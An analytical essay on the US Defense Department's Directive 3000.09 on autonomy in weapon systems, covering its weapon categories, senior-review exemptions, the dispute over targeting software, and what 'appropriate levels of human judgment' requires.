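# DoD Directive 3000.09: Senior Review and Command Approval of Autonomous Weapons

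## What the directive is and how it fits the Pentagon's rules

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The policy covers both lethal and non-lethal force but excludes mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons, among other things.

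The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Many people, including some generals, have thought it stricter than it is. Gregory Allen collected examples of the error in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point." Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar rule for lethal attacks on people. Allen writes that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contains such a rule. Pelini's mistake is more striking because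 the directive exempts some defensive weapons of the kind the colonel worked on even from the extra review.

Human Rights Watch made a related mistake when it described the 2012 version as "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons." Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, attributes this partly to the document's expiry date, which made it look like a temporary halt even though Pentagon directives routinely carried such dates. But Kahn slightly overstates the correction in writing that the policy placed no restrictions on development or use. When a weapon needs senior review, a refusal has the same effect as a ban on that weapon. The flow chart in the 2023 text then ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

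### What a DoD directive is

A DoD directive is a standing internal policy document. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the Pentagon's current rule on such documents, reserves directives for subjects that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense oversees directly. (A September 2025 executive order made "Department of War" a secondary name for the Department of Defense.) Only those two officials may approve a directive, except for the charters of some lower offices. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version of 3000.09 and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, both as Deputy Secretary. Under secretaries and officials of similar standing approve instructions, which are a level below directives and may add general procedures. Manuals give the detailed steps.

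The same rule now limits most directives to 12 pages and excludes procedures from them. The 2023 text of 3000.09 is about twice that long and includes a review process with a flow chart, so reissuing it in the same form would require an exception.

A directive binds the department's components, which include the Secretary's own office, the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It does not bind the public or other parts of the government. To direct outsiders, the Pentagon must publish a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that builds drones therefore has no direct duty under 3000.09, though its contract may create one.

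Statutes override Pentagon policy. Congress passes them, and the Secretary of Defense cannot rewrite them, whereas a Deputy Secretary can replace a directive by signing a new one, and the Secretary can also set policy by memorandum outside the usual drafting process. An operational order directs particular forces to carry out a specific task, such as striking an airfield tonight. A directive has no mission or execution date, and it stays in force until someone revises or cancels it, which should happen within ten years under the Pentagon's rule.

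### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides. How sophisticated the software is does not matter.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from around the early 1990s. Allen writes that in autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, searches for radar signals that match an onboard library of enemy radars, and homes in on and attacks the source when it finds a match. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but no one chooses the specific radar. None of this requires machine learning, and the directive's definition does not mention it.

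A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are an example. A soldier picks a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so the seeker could lock on to the wrong vehicle. The directive still classifies them as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on, so the classification depends partly on how people aim and time the shot.

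Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the meaning of "specific target group." The glossary's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flight of aircraft, and it excludes a general class, such as every tank of one model. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the definition whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the swarm is doing much of the target selection, and it starts to look like an autonomous weapon.

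An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot missile-defense battery is one when its crew sets it to fire automatically at incoming missiles and stays at the console, ready to halt it. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can select and attack a target if the operator does nothing.

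Writers often describe the three categories by a human's position relative to a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", supervised ones to a human "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous weapons to a human "out of the loop". These terms are convenient, but the directive does not use them, and they probably helped spread the belief that policy requires a human in the loop.

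The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what someone intends it to do, so some hardware fits both definitions. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. For approval purposes, the 2023 text treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, but it does not specify how to tell a mode nobody intends to use from one that is switched off for now.

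### How a weapon reaches the troops

The military departments recruit, train and equip forces and manage weapons purchases, while the combatant commands, such as Central Command for the Middle East, run operations with those forces.

A purchase usually begins with a military need and early work in which companies mature the technology and build prototypes. Engineers then hold a preliminary design review to judge whether the design is worth pursuing. For a major program, the next big decision is Milestone B, when a senior acquisition official commits the department to full engineering development. Testing follows, first against the specifications and then with troops in realistic conditions. Production and delivery to units come last.

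The directive requires senior approval at two points in this sequence, before formal development and again before fielding. "Formal development" starts at Milestone B for major programs. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the early phase. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it, and does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

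A service can build an autonomous prototype and fly it on a test range without senior approval under the directive. But if it gives the same prototype to a unit for use in combat, it has fielded the weapon, even if the budget still lists it as a demonstration. The definition of fielding explicitly mentions prototyping efforts, so a service can't avoid the second approval by calling the weapon a prototype.

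### Why the Pentagon wrote it

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated a narrow aim, to minimize the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements." Jane Edwards reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (2023) that the Pentagon gave the same reason when it reissued the policy.

The 2023 text defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of an American operation. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive lists possible causes beyond broken machinery, including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing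 the risk to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon able to do its job.

This definition depends on intent rather than authority. If an operator deliberately fired at a target without orders, the strike would not have counted as an unintended engagement under the 2012 wording, which referred only to what "human operators did not intend". The 2023 wording adds commanders, so it arguably covers such a strike, since the commander never meant to hit the target. But the directive's safeguards mostly address malfunctions and interference by outsiders, rather than insiders who misuse a working weapon.

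### Approving a weapon and ordering its use

Senior review results in permission to develop or field a kind of weapon, which could be called type approval. Certifying a new aircraft model is similar, in that it does not clear any particular flight for takeoff. To use the weapon in an operation, forces also need use authorization, an order from someone with the authority to give it. The directive uses neither term, but the distinction follows from how the Pentagon works.

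Different people approve the weapon and order its use. Before development, the reviewers are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Their role as reviewers doesn't give any of these four officials authority to order a strike. By statute, in the text published by GovInfo, the operational chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs may pass orders along but has no command authority.

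The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the control and command of the military traces the present division between the services and the combatant commanders to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress divided their roles sharply because operations had gone badly in Iran in 1980 and Lebanon in 1983, and some observers blamed confusion over which of them was in charge.

The directive has only brief rules on the use of these weapons. People who authorize, direct or carry out their use must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom the military may use force. Combatant commanders must also keep each weapon within the terms of its approval. For example, they may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work autonomously unless the new use is exempt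 or has its own senior approval. Approval of a weapon type therefore limits what a commander can order, but it is not itself an order to use the weapon, and the directive does not specify who may give one.

The opening of the US campaign against Iran in February 2026 shows how such an order reaches commanders. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a Pentagon briefing that Central Command received President Trump's go order through Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on February 27: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, an official Pentagon News report by C. Todd Lopez, gives nearly the same wording.

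Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, now had the order. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 164*, combatant commanders direct the forces assigned to them and prescribe the chain of command below, so they can choose the route an order takes. Cooper had separate Army, Navy and Air Force commanders for the region. For aircraft, an order from this level normally becomes a tasking that assigns targets and times to particular units, and squadron leaders then brief their crews. Caine described pilots rehearsing their strikes one last time and crews loading weapons. The attack began at 1:15 a.m. Washington time, a little over nine and a half hours after the President's message, and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first day.

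The President named none of those targets in his three short sentences. Planners had prepared the targets over months, and in some cases years, and people further down the chain matched weapons to them. The rules of engagement were a separate choice, and Hegseth said the campaign ran with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement." An administration can loosen those rules for one campaign without reopening any weapon's type approval, as long as the weapon stays within the missions, settings and targets its reviewers approved.

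Suppose the first wave had included an autonomous weapon like the Harpy. Senior officials would have decided long before whether the US military could field it and for what purposes. Cooper and the officers under him would have decided whether to use it in that attack and over which part of Iran. A crew would have launched it, but no person would have chosen which radar it struck. The 2023 text requires protection against tampering and against interference by unauthorized parties, but it does not require the weapon to check that the people launching it have a valid order.

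## Which weapons need senior review and which are exempt

The 2023 directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at incoming missiles is usually exempt, even though it can attack targets that no person has picked. A Harpy can do the same, but it would need review before an American service could develop or field it. The conditions for exemption are narrower than the common summary that defensive weapons are exempt.

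### What the directive covers

DoD Directive 3000.09 covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It also covers weapons that apply "non-kinetic" force, which works by something other than impact or explosion, such as radio energy.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Some of these exclusions need little explanation, since an unguided bomb selects no target and a soldier steers a wire-guided missile until it hits. Excluding mines is harder to justify by the directive's own logic, because a mine goes off under whatever vehicle or person triggers it,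 and nobody chooses that victim. The text contains no explanation for excluding them.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, even those that fly and search entirely by themselves. Paul Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An unarmed drone that finds targets for someone else's missiles is also outside the directive when considered alone. Targeting software raises the same difficulty because it carries no weapons either. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

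Exempt weapons skip senior review but must meet the directive's other requirements, unlike excluded systems, which the directive doesn't cover at all. The Patriot battery, for example, is exempt but still needs realistic testing and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that systems defending bases and ships are exempt because they have existed for decades and the ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe.

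### The exemptions

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It starts with a proposal to develop or field a new or modified weapon and contains four yes-or-no questions about exemptions. A yes to any of them returns the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process, and four noes send it to the senior officials. One question combines two unrelated situations, weapons that fall within an earlier senior approval and weapons that the Pentagon intends to use only as semi-autonomous ones. The other three match the remaining exemptions. The chart shortens some conditions (it omits "local defense", for example), so a program office would also need to check the policy paragraph, which has these:

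| Exempt weapon | Operator's role | Permitted targets | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the targets | People or materiel | No mode in which the weapon is intended to work autonomously |
| Autonomous weapon defending an installation with personnel or a crewed platform | Supervises and can stop it | Materiel only | Local defense, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks |
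| Autonomous weapon defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels | Supervises and can stop it | Materiel only | The vehicles or vessels are on operational deployment |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No supervision required | Materiel only | Compliance with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons |

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. So the exemption can cover a gun that shoots down a crewed aircraft and kills the pilot, because the gun aims at the aircraft. A sentry gun that recognizes and shoots intruders on foot needs senior review, even if a guard watches it and can stop it.

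The directive does not define time-critical or saturation attacks. In ordinary usage, a time-critical attack leaves people too little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than they can handle. In either case, waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing a ship or base. The exemption also requires that the weapon "intercept" the attack. A battery that shoots down incoming rockets qualifies, but one that automatically fires back at the launcher probably does not, because destroying the launcher does not stop the rockets already in the air.

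Under the 2012 version, the exempt weapon had to be in the same place as people. Scharre explains that this let them shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows networked defense, in which the weapon may be somewhere else and supervision may depend on a communications link. Relying on a link probably limits the exemption, because a weapon counts as supervised only if its design lets operators stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A remote battery that keeps firing after jamming cuts off its operators would have trouble qualifying, but it would have a much better case if it stopped by itself when the link dropped.

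The exemption for defending crewless vehicles and vessels, which the Pentagon added in 2023, has fewer conditions. Scharre notes that the Pentagon can now put a supervised Aegis, the Navy's automated air-defense system, on a crewless ship without special approval, and that the exemption omits the wording about time-critical and saturation attacks. It also omits the words "local defense" and "intercept". Read literally, the rules for automatically defending a crewless ship are looser than those for defending a crewed one. A service could argue that a supervised weapon is "defending" a crewless ship when it destroys a missile launcher on shore before the launcher fires. The drafters may not have intended this, but nothing in the exemption clearly rules it out.

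The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force could cover a device that finds vehicles and stalls their engines with radio energy. It would not cover a device that fires rubber bullets at people, because the force is kinetic and the targets are human.

The directive mostly leaves it to the organization developing a weapon to decide whether the weapon is exempt. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires a written determination, which should come before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box to check. The old directive did not require a determination, so a program could complete the acquisition process without anyone asking whether it needed senior review. A Pentagon working group can advise on the question, but only when the developer asks. A service that would rather avoid the review therefore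 makes the initial decision about whether its weapon needs one, though it must record its reasoning.

### Specific target groups and intended use

Weapons that use lethal force to attack, rather than to defend something, are exempt from senior review only if they are semi-autonomous. Most hard cases therefore depend on whether an operator has selected the targets.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, as completing an attack by itself once a human has selected the target, which would make it semi-autonomous under the directive. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones.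 Tan writes in Just Security that after losing radio contact, the drones could still adjust course, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate. Operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. An American version would probably be semi-autonomous too, because the aircraft parked at a particular airfield are a discrete group.

Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. The 2012 version used the phrase without defining it, which caused considerable confusion over how much a semi-autonomous weapon could do. The practical test is whether the operator picked out particular things, such as "the six tanks at the river crossing," or only gave the weapon a description, such as "any T-72," and left it to identify which objects match. The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or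 a specific group of targets" to attack, so a weapon that matches objects to a description is selecting targets.

Some cases fall between these. Tan suggests that "any armored vehicle" is too broad, but notes that the Pentagon has not explained how narrowly defined a group must be. An order to attack every tank in a valley refers to particular tanks if scouts have just seen a dozen there, but it is an order to search if nobody has looked. The directive does not specify how recent or detailed the operator's knowledge must be.

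The word "intended" is also ambiguous, because the directive does not specify whose intention counts. The manufacturer, the service that buys a weapon and the commander who uses it could each intend something different. Tan describes the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone whose manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. For an American weapon, officials would presumably go by the intention in the program's documents, training and tactics, since they can check those, and commanders then have to keep to it.

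### Worked examples

The Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles, aircraft and other close threats. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it but can switch on an automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon. It is exempt because an operator supervises it, it fires at materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against a saturation attack. A defensive purpose alone is not enough, although Horowitz explains the exemption by calling the gun "purely defensive". If the Navy set the gun to recognize and shoot swimmers, the gun would lose the exemption because its targets would be people, even though it would still be defending the ship.

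A homing missile that locks on after launch normally counts as semi-autonomous because of the tactics its crew follows. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, finds a target with computer vision and attacks it, and that no one can overrule. Horowitz writes that its seeker is simply smarter than that of the AIM-120, an existing air-to-air missile. Under the directive, how smart the seeker is doesn't affect the classification, but a smarter seeker also lets a pilot fire with less idea of what is out there. The missile is semi-autonomous if the pilot fires it at a particular flight of enemy aircraft. It is autonomous if the pilot fires it into a patch of sky to attack whatever enemy aircraft it finds, and the Air Force needs senior approval for the missile if it intends to allow such shots.

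The clearest case of a weapon that needs senior review is a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like the Harpy, sent to find and attack any tank of one model. The munition is autonomous because one model of tank is a general class, and no exemption covers it. It would need review even if an operator watched the video and could call off the attack, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive uses. However, the munition would be semi-autonomous if it had to wait for the operator to choose each tank, or if the operator sent it against a particular tank company that scouts had located.

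The same reasoning applies to another of Horowitz's examples, a future robotic combat aircraft authorized to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. Horowitz uses it to argue that a commander can exercise human judgment by ordering the mission, without approving each shot. That may be right, but "enemy bombers" is a general class of targets, so the aircraft would be autonomous and would need senior review.

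Suppose a drone has a software setting that determines whether it waits for an operator to choose its target. If the Army expects troops to use the autonomous setting, even rarely, the drone needs senior review. The 2023 text refers to modes in which the weapon is "intended to function" autonomously, so Scharre's reading that any autonomous mode triggers review is slightly too strong. If the manufacturer wrote the autonomous mode for another customer, and the Army buys the drone with the setting locked and trains nobody to use it, the Army can plausibly call the drone semi-autonomous. Unlocking the setting later would be a modification, and Kahn notes that adding autonomous functions triggers the review even for a weapon that has been in use for years.

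Still, this exemption can depend on little more than paperwork, training and a software lock. Transformer observes that humans stay involved in today's weapons often because of hardware limits but sometimes only because of a software choice, which is easy to reverse during a war. The most likely reason to reverse it is jamming. The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not select new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but the result is probably similar, because a drone programmed to select new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and therefore needs review.

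Targeting software is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a program in a data center combines sensor feeds to identify targets for drones. If the program suggests targets and an officer selects among them, the arrangement is semi-autonomous. If the program selects the targets itself and sends one to each drone, the drones are not autonomous by themselves, because each attacks only the target it receives. They are not semi-autonomous either, because an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and the directive defines an operator as a person. The program selects the targets, but it might fall under the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems.

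The sensible solution is to classify the software and the drones together. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary. *Weapons System*, a glossary page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives that definition as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, services and personnel "required for self-sufficiency". Drones that cannot attack without the software's instructions are not self-sufficient without it. Together they form a weapon system that can select and engage targets without an operator, so they need senior review unless an exemption applies. This reading is weaker when the software serves many kinds of weapon that can also work without it, because a program office could then argue that the software is only a planning tool.

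### The dispute over targeting software

The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 made the treatment of such software a practical question. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They want the definition to cover command software explicitly.

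Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that coordinates it. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and hitting one target with one drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Only software can coordinate drones in the numbers that armies now use. Ukraine's Delta system already combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal acquisition program. If the definition covers only the drone, Bondar and Mande argue, the rules on testing and accountability will not apply to the software that makes the lethal decision.

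This evidence shows that command software is important, but not that it already chooses targets by itself. According to CSIS, Delta's functions include mapping, keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, analyzing video and messaging. Bondar and Mande write that the software will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator. They also concede that the current definition is based on function rather than hardware, so their complaint is largely about how people read it. Most of their paper is about how the US military could adopt autonomy faster.

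Their concern is still reasonable. Transformer explains that a cheap computer on board a drone can make the split-second visual judgments while larger models in the cloud handle everything else. A powerful model in the cloud could therefore help a drone kill without human approval, so a rule based on where the software runs would be easy to get around.

But Bondar and Mande's proposal may be too broad. Their definition requires an agent to select and engage targets, yet they write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that sorts intelligence reports or schedules refueling flights, and senior officials could not usefully review every such program.

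Tan argues in Just Security for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. Tan wants the Pentagon to define specific target groups more precisely and to clarify where newer uses of AI fit. Scale AI, for example, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear how the directive would classify these systems, and expects that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. Tan sees much the same gap as Bondar and Mande. They differ mainly over whether the Pentagon should redefine autonomous weapons or clarify how the existing definitions apply.

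The US government had already argued for the existing definition in a 2024 submission to the United Nations. It said the important issue is whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated the weapon's reasoning is. Advances in the field could make technical criteria obsolete. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for international talks in Geneva, expressed wariness about even negotiating a definition and favored identifying the weapons' characteristics instead.

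The argument for a functional definition has held up well. The same short definition covers both the decades-old Harpy and a swarm of drones commanded by a modern AI model. If it relied on the word "agent", the Pentagon would soon have to define that too, because the term has no settled meaning.

The current definition has no rule for cases in which several machines share the work of selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon could add one without redefining autonomous weapons, by requiring officials to assess software together with the weapons it commands whenever no person in between selects the targets. Even with that rule, both senior approvals would come before fielding, while a program like Maven could gain the ability to assign targets through a software update years later. The directive requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially, but someone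 would first have to notice that an update had turned a planning tool into part of a weapon.

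## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every weapon the directive covers must meet its standard on human judgment, including those exempt from senior review. The standard has to fit both a Patriot battery, whose crew can stop it at any moment, and a Harpy, which may find its target hours after anyone last made a decision about it. The drafters made it fit both by leaving "appropriate" undefined.

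### The wording and the requirements around it

The 2023 version of the directive calls for weapons "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. This is mainly a rule for designers, and a weapon can satisfy it by making judgment possible, even if a particular commander later exercises very little. People who order or carry out an attack have a separate duty to act with appropriate care, and if the weapon uses AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles also call on them to exercise appropriate judgment. The design rule concerns decisions to use force in general, so it doesn't require anyone to look at each target before the weapon attacks.

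Some of the related requirements are more concrete. Testing must provide enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get new input from an operator before continuing. Human Rights Watch, which criticizes much of the directive, considers the limit on area an improvement because the 2012 version's design rule mentioned only time. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could approve a search of ten minutes or ten hours, as long as the weapon reliably keeps to it.

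The controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand. They should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will. A Patriot crew, for example, should be able to tell at a glance whether the battery will fire by itself or wait for them. The controls and displays must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The military services have to certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

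A missile can meet the rule on deactivating functions if its crew can switch off its automatic mode before launch, even if nobody can recall it afterward. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let people stop an engagement. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, overstates the rule when it says commanders and operators must keep the ability to intervene and override.

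One of the Pentagon's AI principles, however, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That is hard to reconcile with an AI-guided missile that nobody can call off, and the directive doesn't explain how to do it. A program office might argue that it meets the principle because it could withdraw that model of missile from service, or because the missile shuts itself down when something goes wrong.

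### How the US government reads the phrase

The fullest official explanation of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the United States wrote for UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. It explains the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 version uses the same phrase.

The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of a single weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, for example, can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. According to the paper, such cases are likely to become more common as the technology improves.

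The paper also separates judgment about force from control over the weapon. An operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes the machine recommends. Conversely, automation can free an operator from basic tasks and leave more time to understand the wider situation. A machine can even serve human intentions by taking control away. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes the controls when a plane is about to fly into the ground and returns them once the danger has passed.

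The first of these points is strong, and the evidence on how people use automation supports it. The aircraft example is less persuasive because the designers could know in advance that no pilot wants to hit the ground. Whether a particular truck is worth attacking, given who is standing near it, depends on facts that people may not know until the weapon gets there.

On the official reading, people can exercise judgment when they plan an attack and send the weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The 2018 paper adds that nobody has to program the weapon to make legal assessments, such as whether something is a military objective. Commanders must make those assessments and remain responsible for them, however sophisticated the weapon is.

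### A decision made hours before impact

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's air-defense radars before a raid. At 6:00, the commander approves the launch of a drone like the Harpy. It may search a box 20 kilometers on a side between 8:00 and 14:00 and attack only sources whose signals match either of two military radar models. Planners have checked that no civilian equipment in the area gives off similar signals and that the known radar sites are far from housing. The crew launches the drone at 7:00. At 12:30, the drone detects a matching radar, dives and destroys it.

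No one selected that particular radar, and the last human decision came five and a half hours before the impact. Under the official reading, the attack can still involve an appropriate level of judgment, because the commander decided what kind of object to attack, where and when to attack, and whether the likely harm to civilians was acceptable. The 2018 paper makes the same argument about an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, comparing its use to artillery fire at an area that is itself a lawful target. It also notes that many countries already use weapons that home in on the signals of enemy radars.

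The directive's limits matter most when something changes. If the drone drifts out of the box, it must end the engagement or request new input. It must do the same at 14:00, even if it has fuel left.

Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire at 10:00. According to the 2018 paper, an attack on an authorized target can become an unintended engagement if the facts change significantly after the authorization, and the paper gives a ceasefire as its example. The crew can call the drone off if the radio link works and the drone's designers included that option. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drone will keep searching until 14:00. A shorter search window would reduce this danger, but it would also give the enemy an easy defense, since radar crews could switch off their radars and wait.

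The case is harder if the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital at 11:00. The radar's location, its signal and the time meet every limit the commander set, so the drone attacks. Whether the commander exercised enough judgment depends on whether anyone should have foreseen at 6:00 that the enemy might do this, and on whether the commander chose limits that accounted for it.

How long an autonomous weapon operates matters less than how much can change in that time. Six hours may be reasonable over open ocean, where almost every large vessel emitting military radar signals is a warship, but ten minutes may be too long in a crowded city. Horowitz similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly when the battlefield is "cleaner", and expects that an autonomous tank, which could encounter many kinds of people and objects, would need much more human oversight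 and a narrower mission. The directive allows commanders to reason this way but doesn't explain how.

### The Pentagon's "in the loop" statement

In June 2026, after the White House ordered an update of the directive, some Democrats in Congress worried that the Pentagon would remove people from decisions to kill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defense official, who responded that the Pentagon's position in the directive is that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever forces use autonomous functions.

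The directive does not say that a human will always be "in the loop," and Horowitz says its drafters left out that phrase on purpose. Its approval process exists partly so that the Pentagon can field weapons that choose their own targets. If being in the loop means approving each attack, humans are not always in it, since the Phalanx has had an automatic mode for decades.

Horowitz distinguishes a tactical loop, in which someone approves a particular attack, from an operational loop, in which someone authorizes the mission and sends forces to carry it out. People are always in the operational loop. Read more charitably, the official may have meant that loop, since the statement also placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, much as the 2018 paper does. But in that sense a human is in the loop for an unguided bomb, or for the drone that hit the radar by the hospital.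 The statement would then be true of nearly every weapon and would not answer the lawmakers' concern.

Horowitz proposed in 2025 that the Pentagon stop using phrases like "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons, because they imply constant human oversight that even ordinary weapons don't have. His main worry was that officers who wrongly believe the rules require a human in the loop will hold back useful weapons. The NOTUS statement shows the opposite danger, that members of Congress will believe the directive contains a safeguard that it doesn't. The exception is nuclear weapons, for which the Pentagon's 2022 policy promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

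### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaign groups want a stricter standard, which they usually call "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans both weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control and autonomous weapons that target people, and that regulates the rest. The directive bans neither kind of weapon outright. An autonomous weapon that targets people needs senior review, but the reviewers may approve it.

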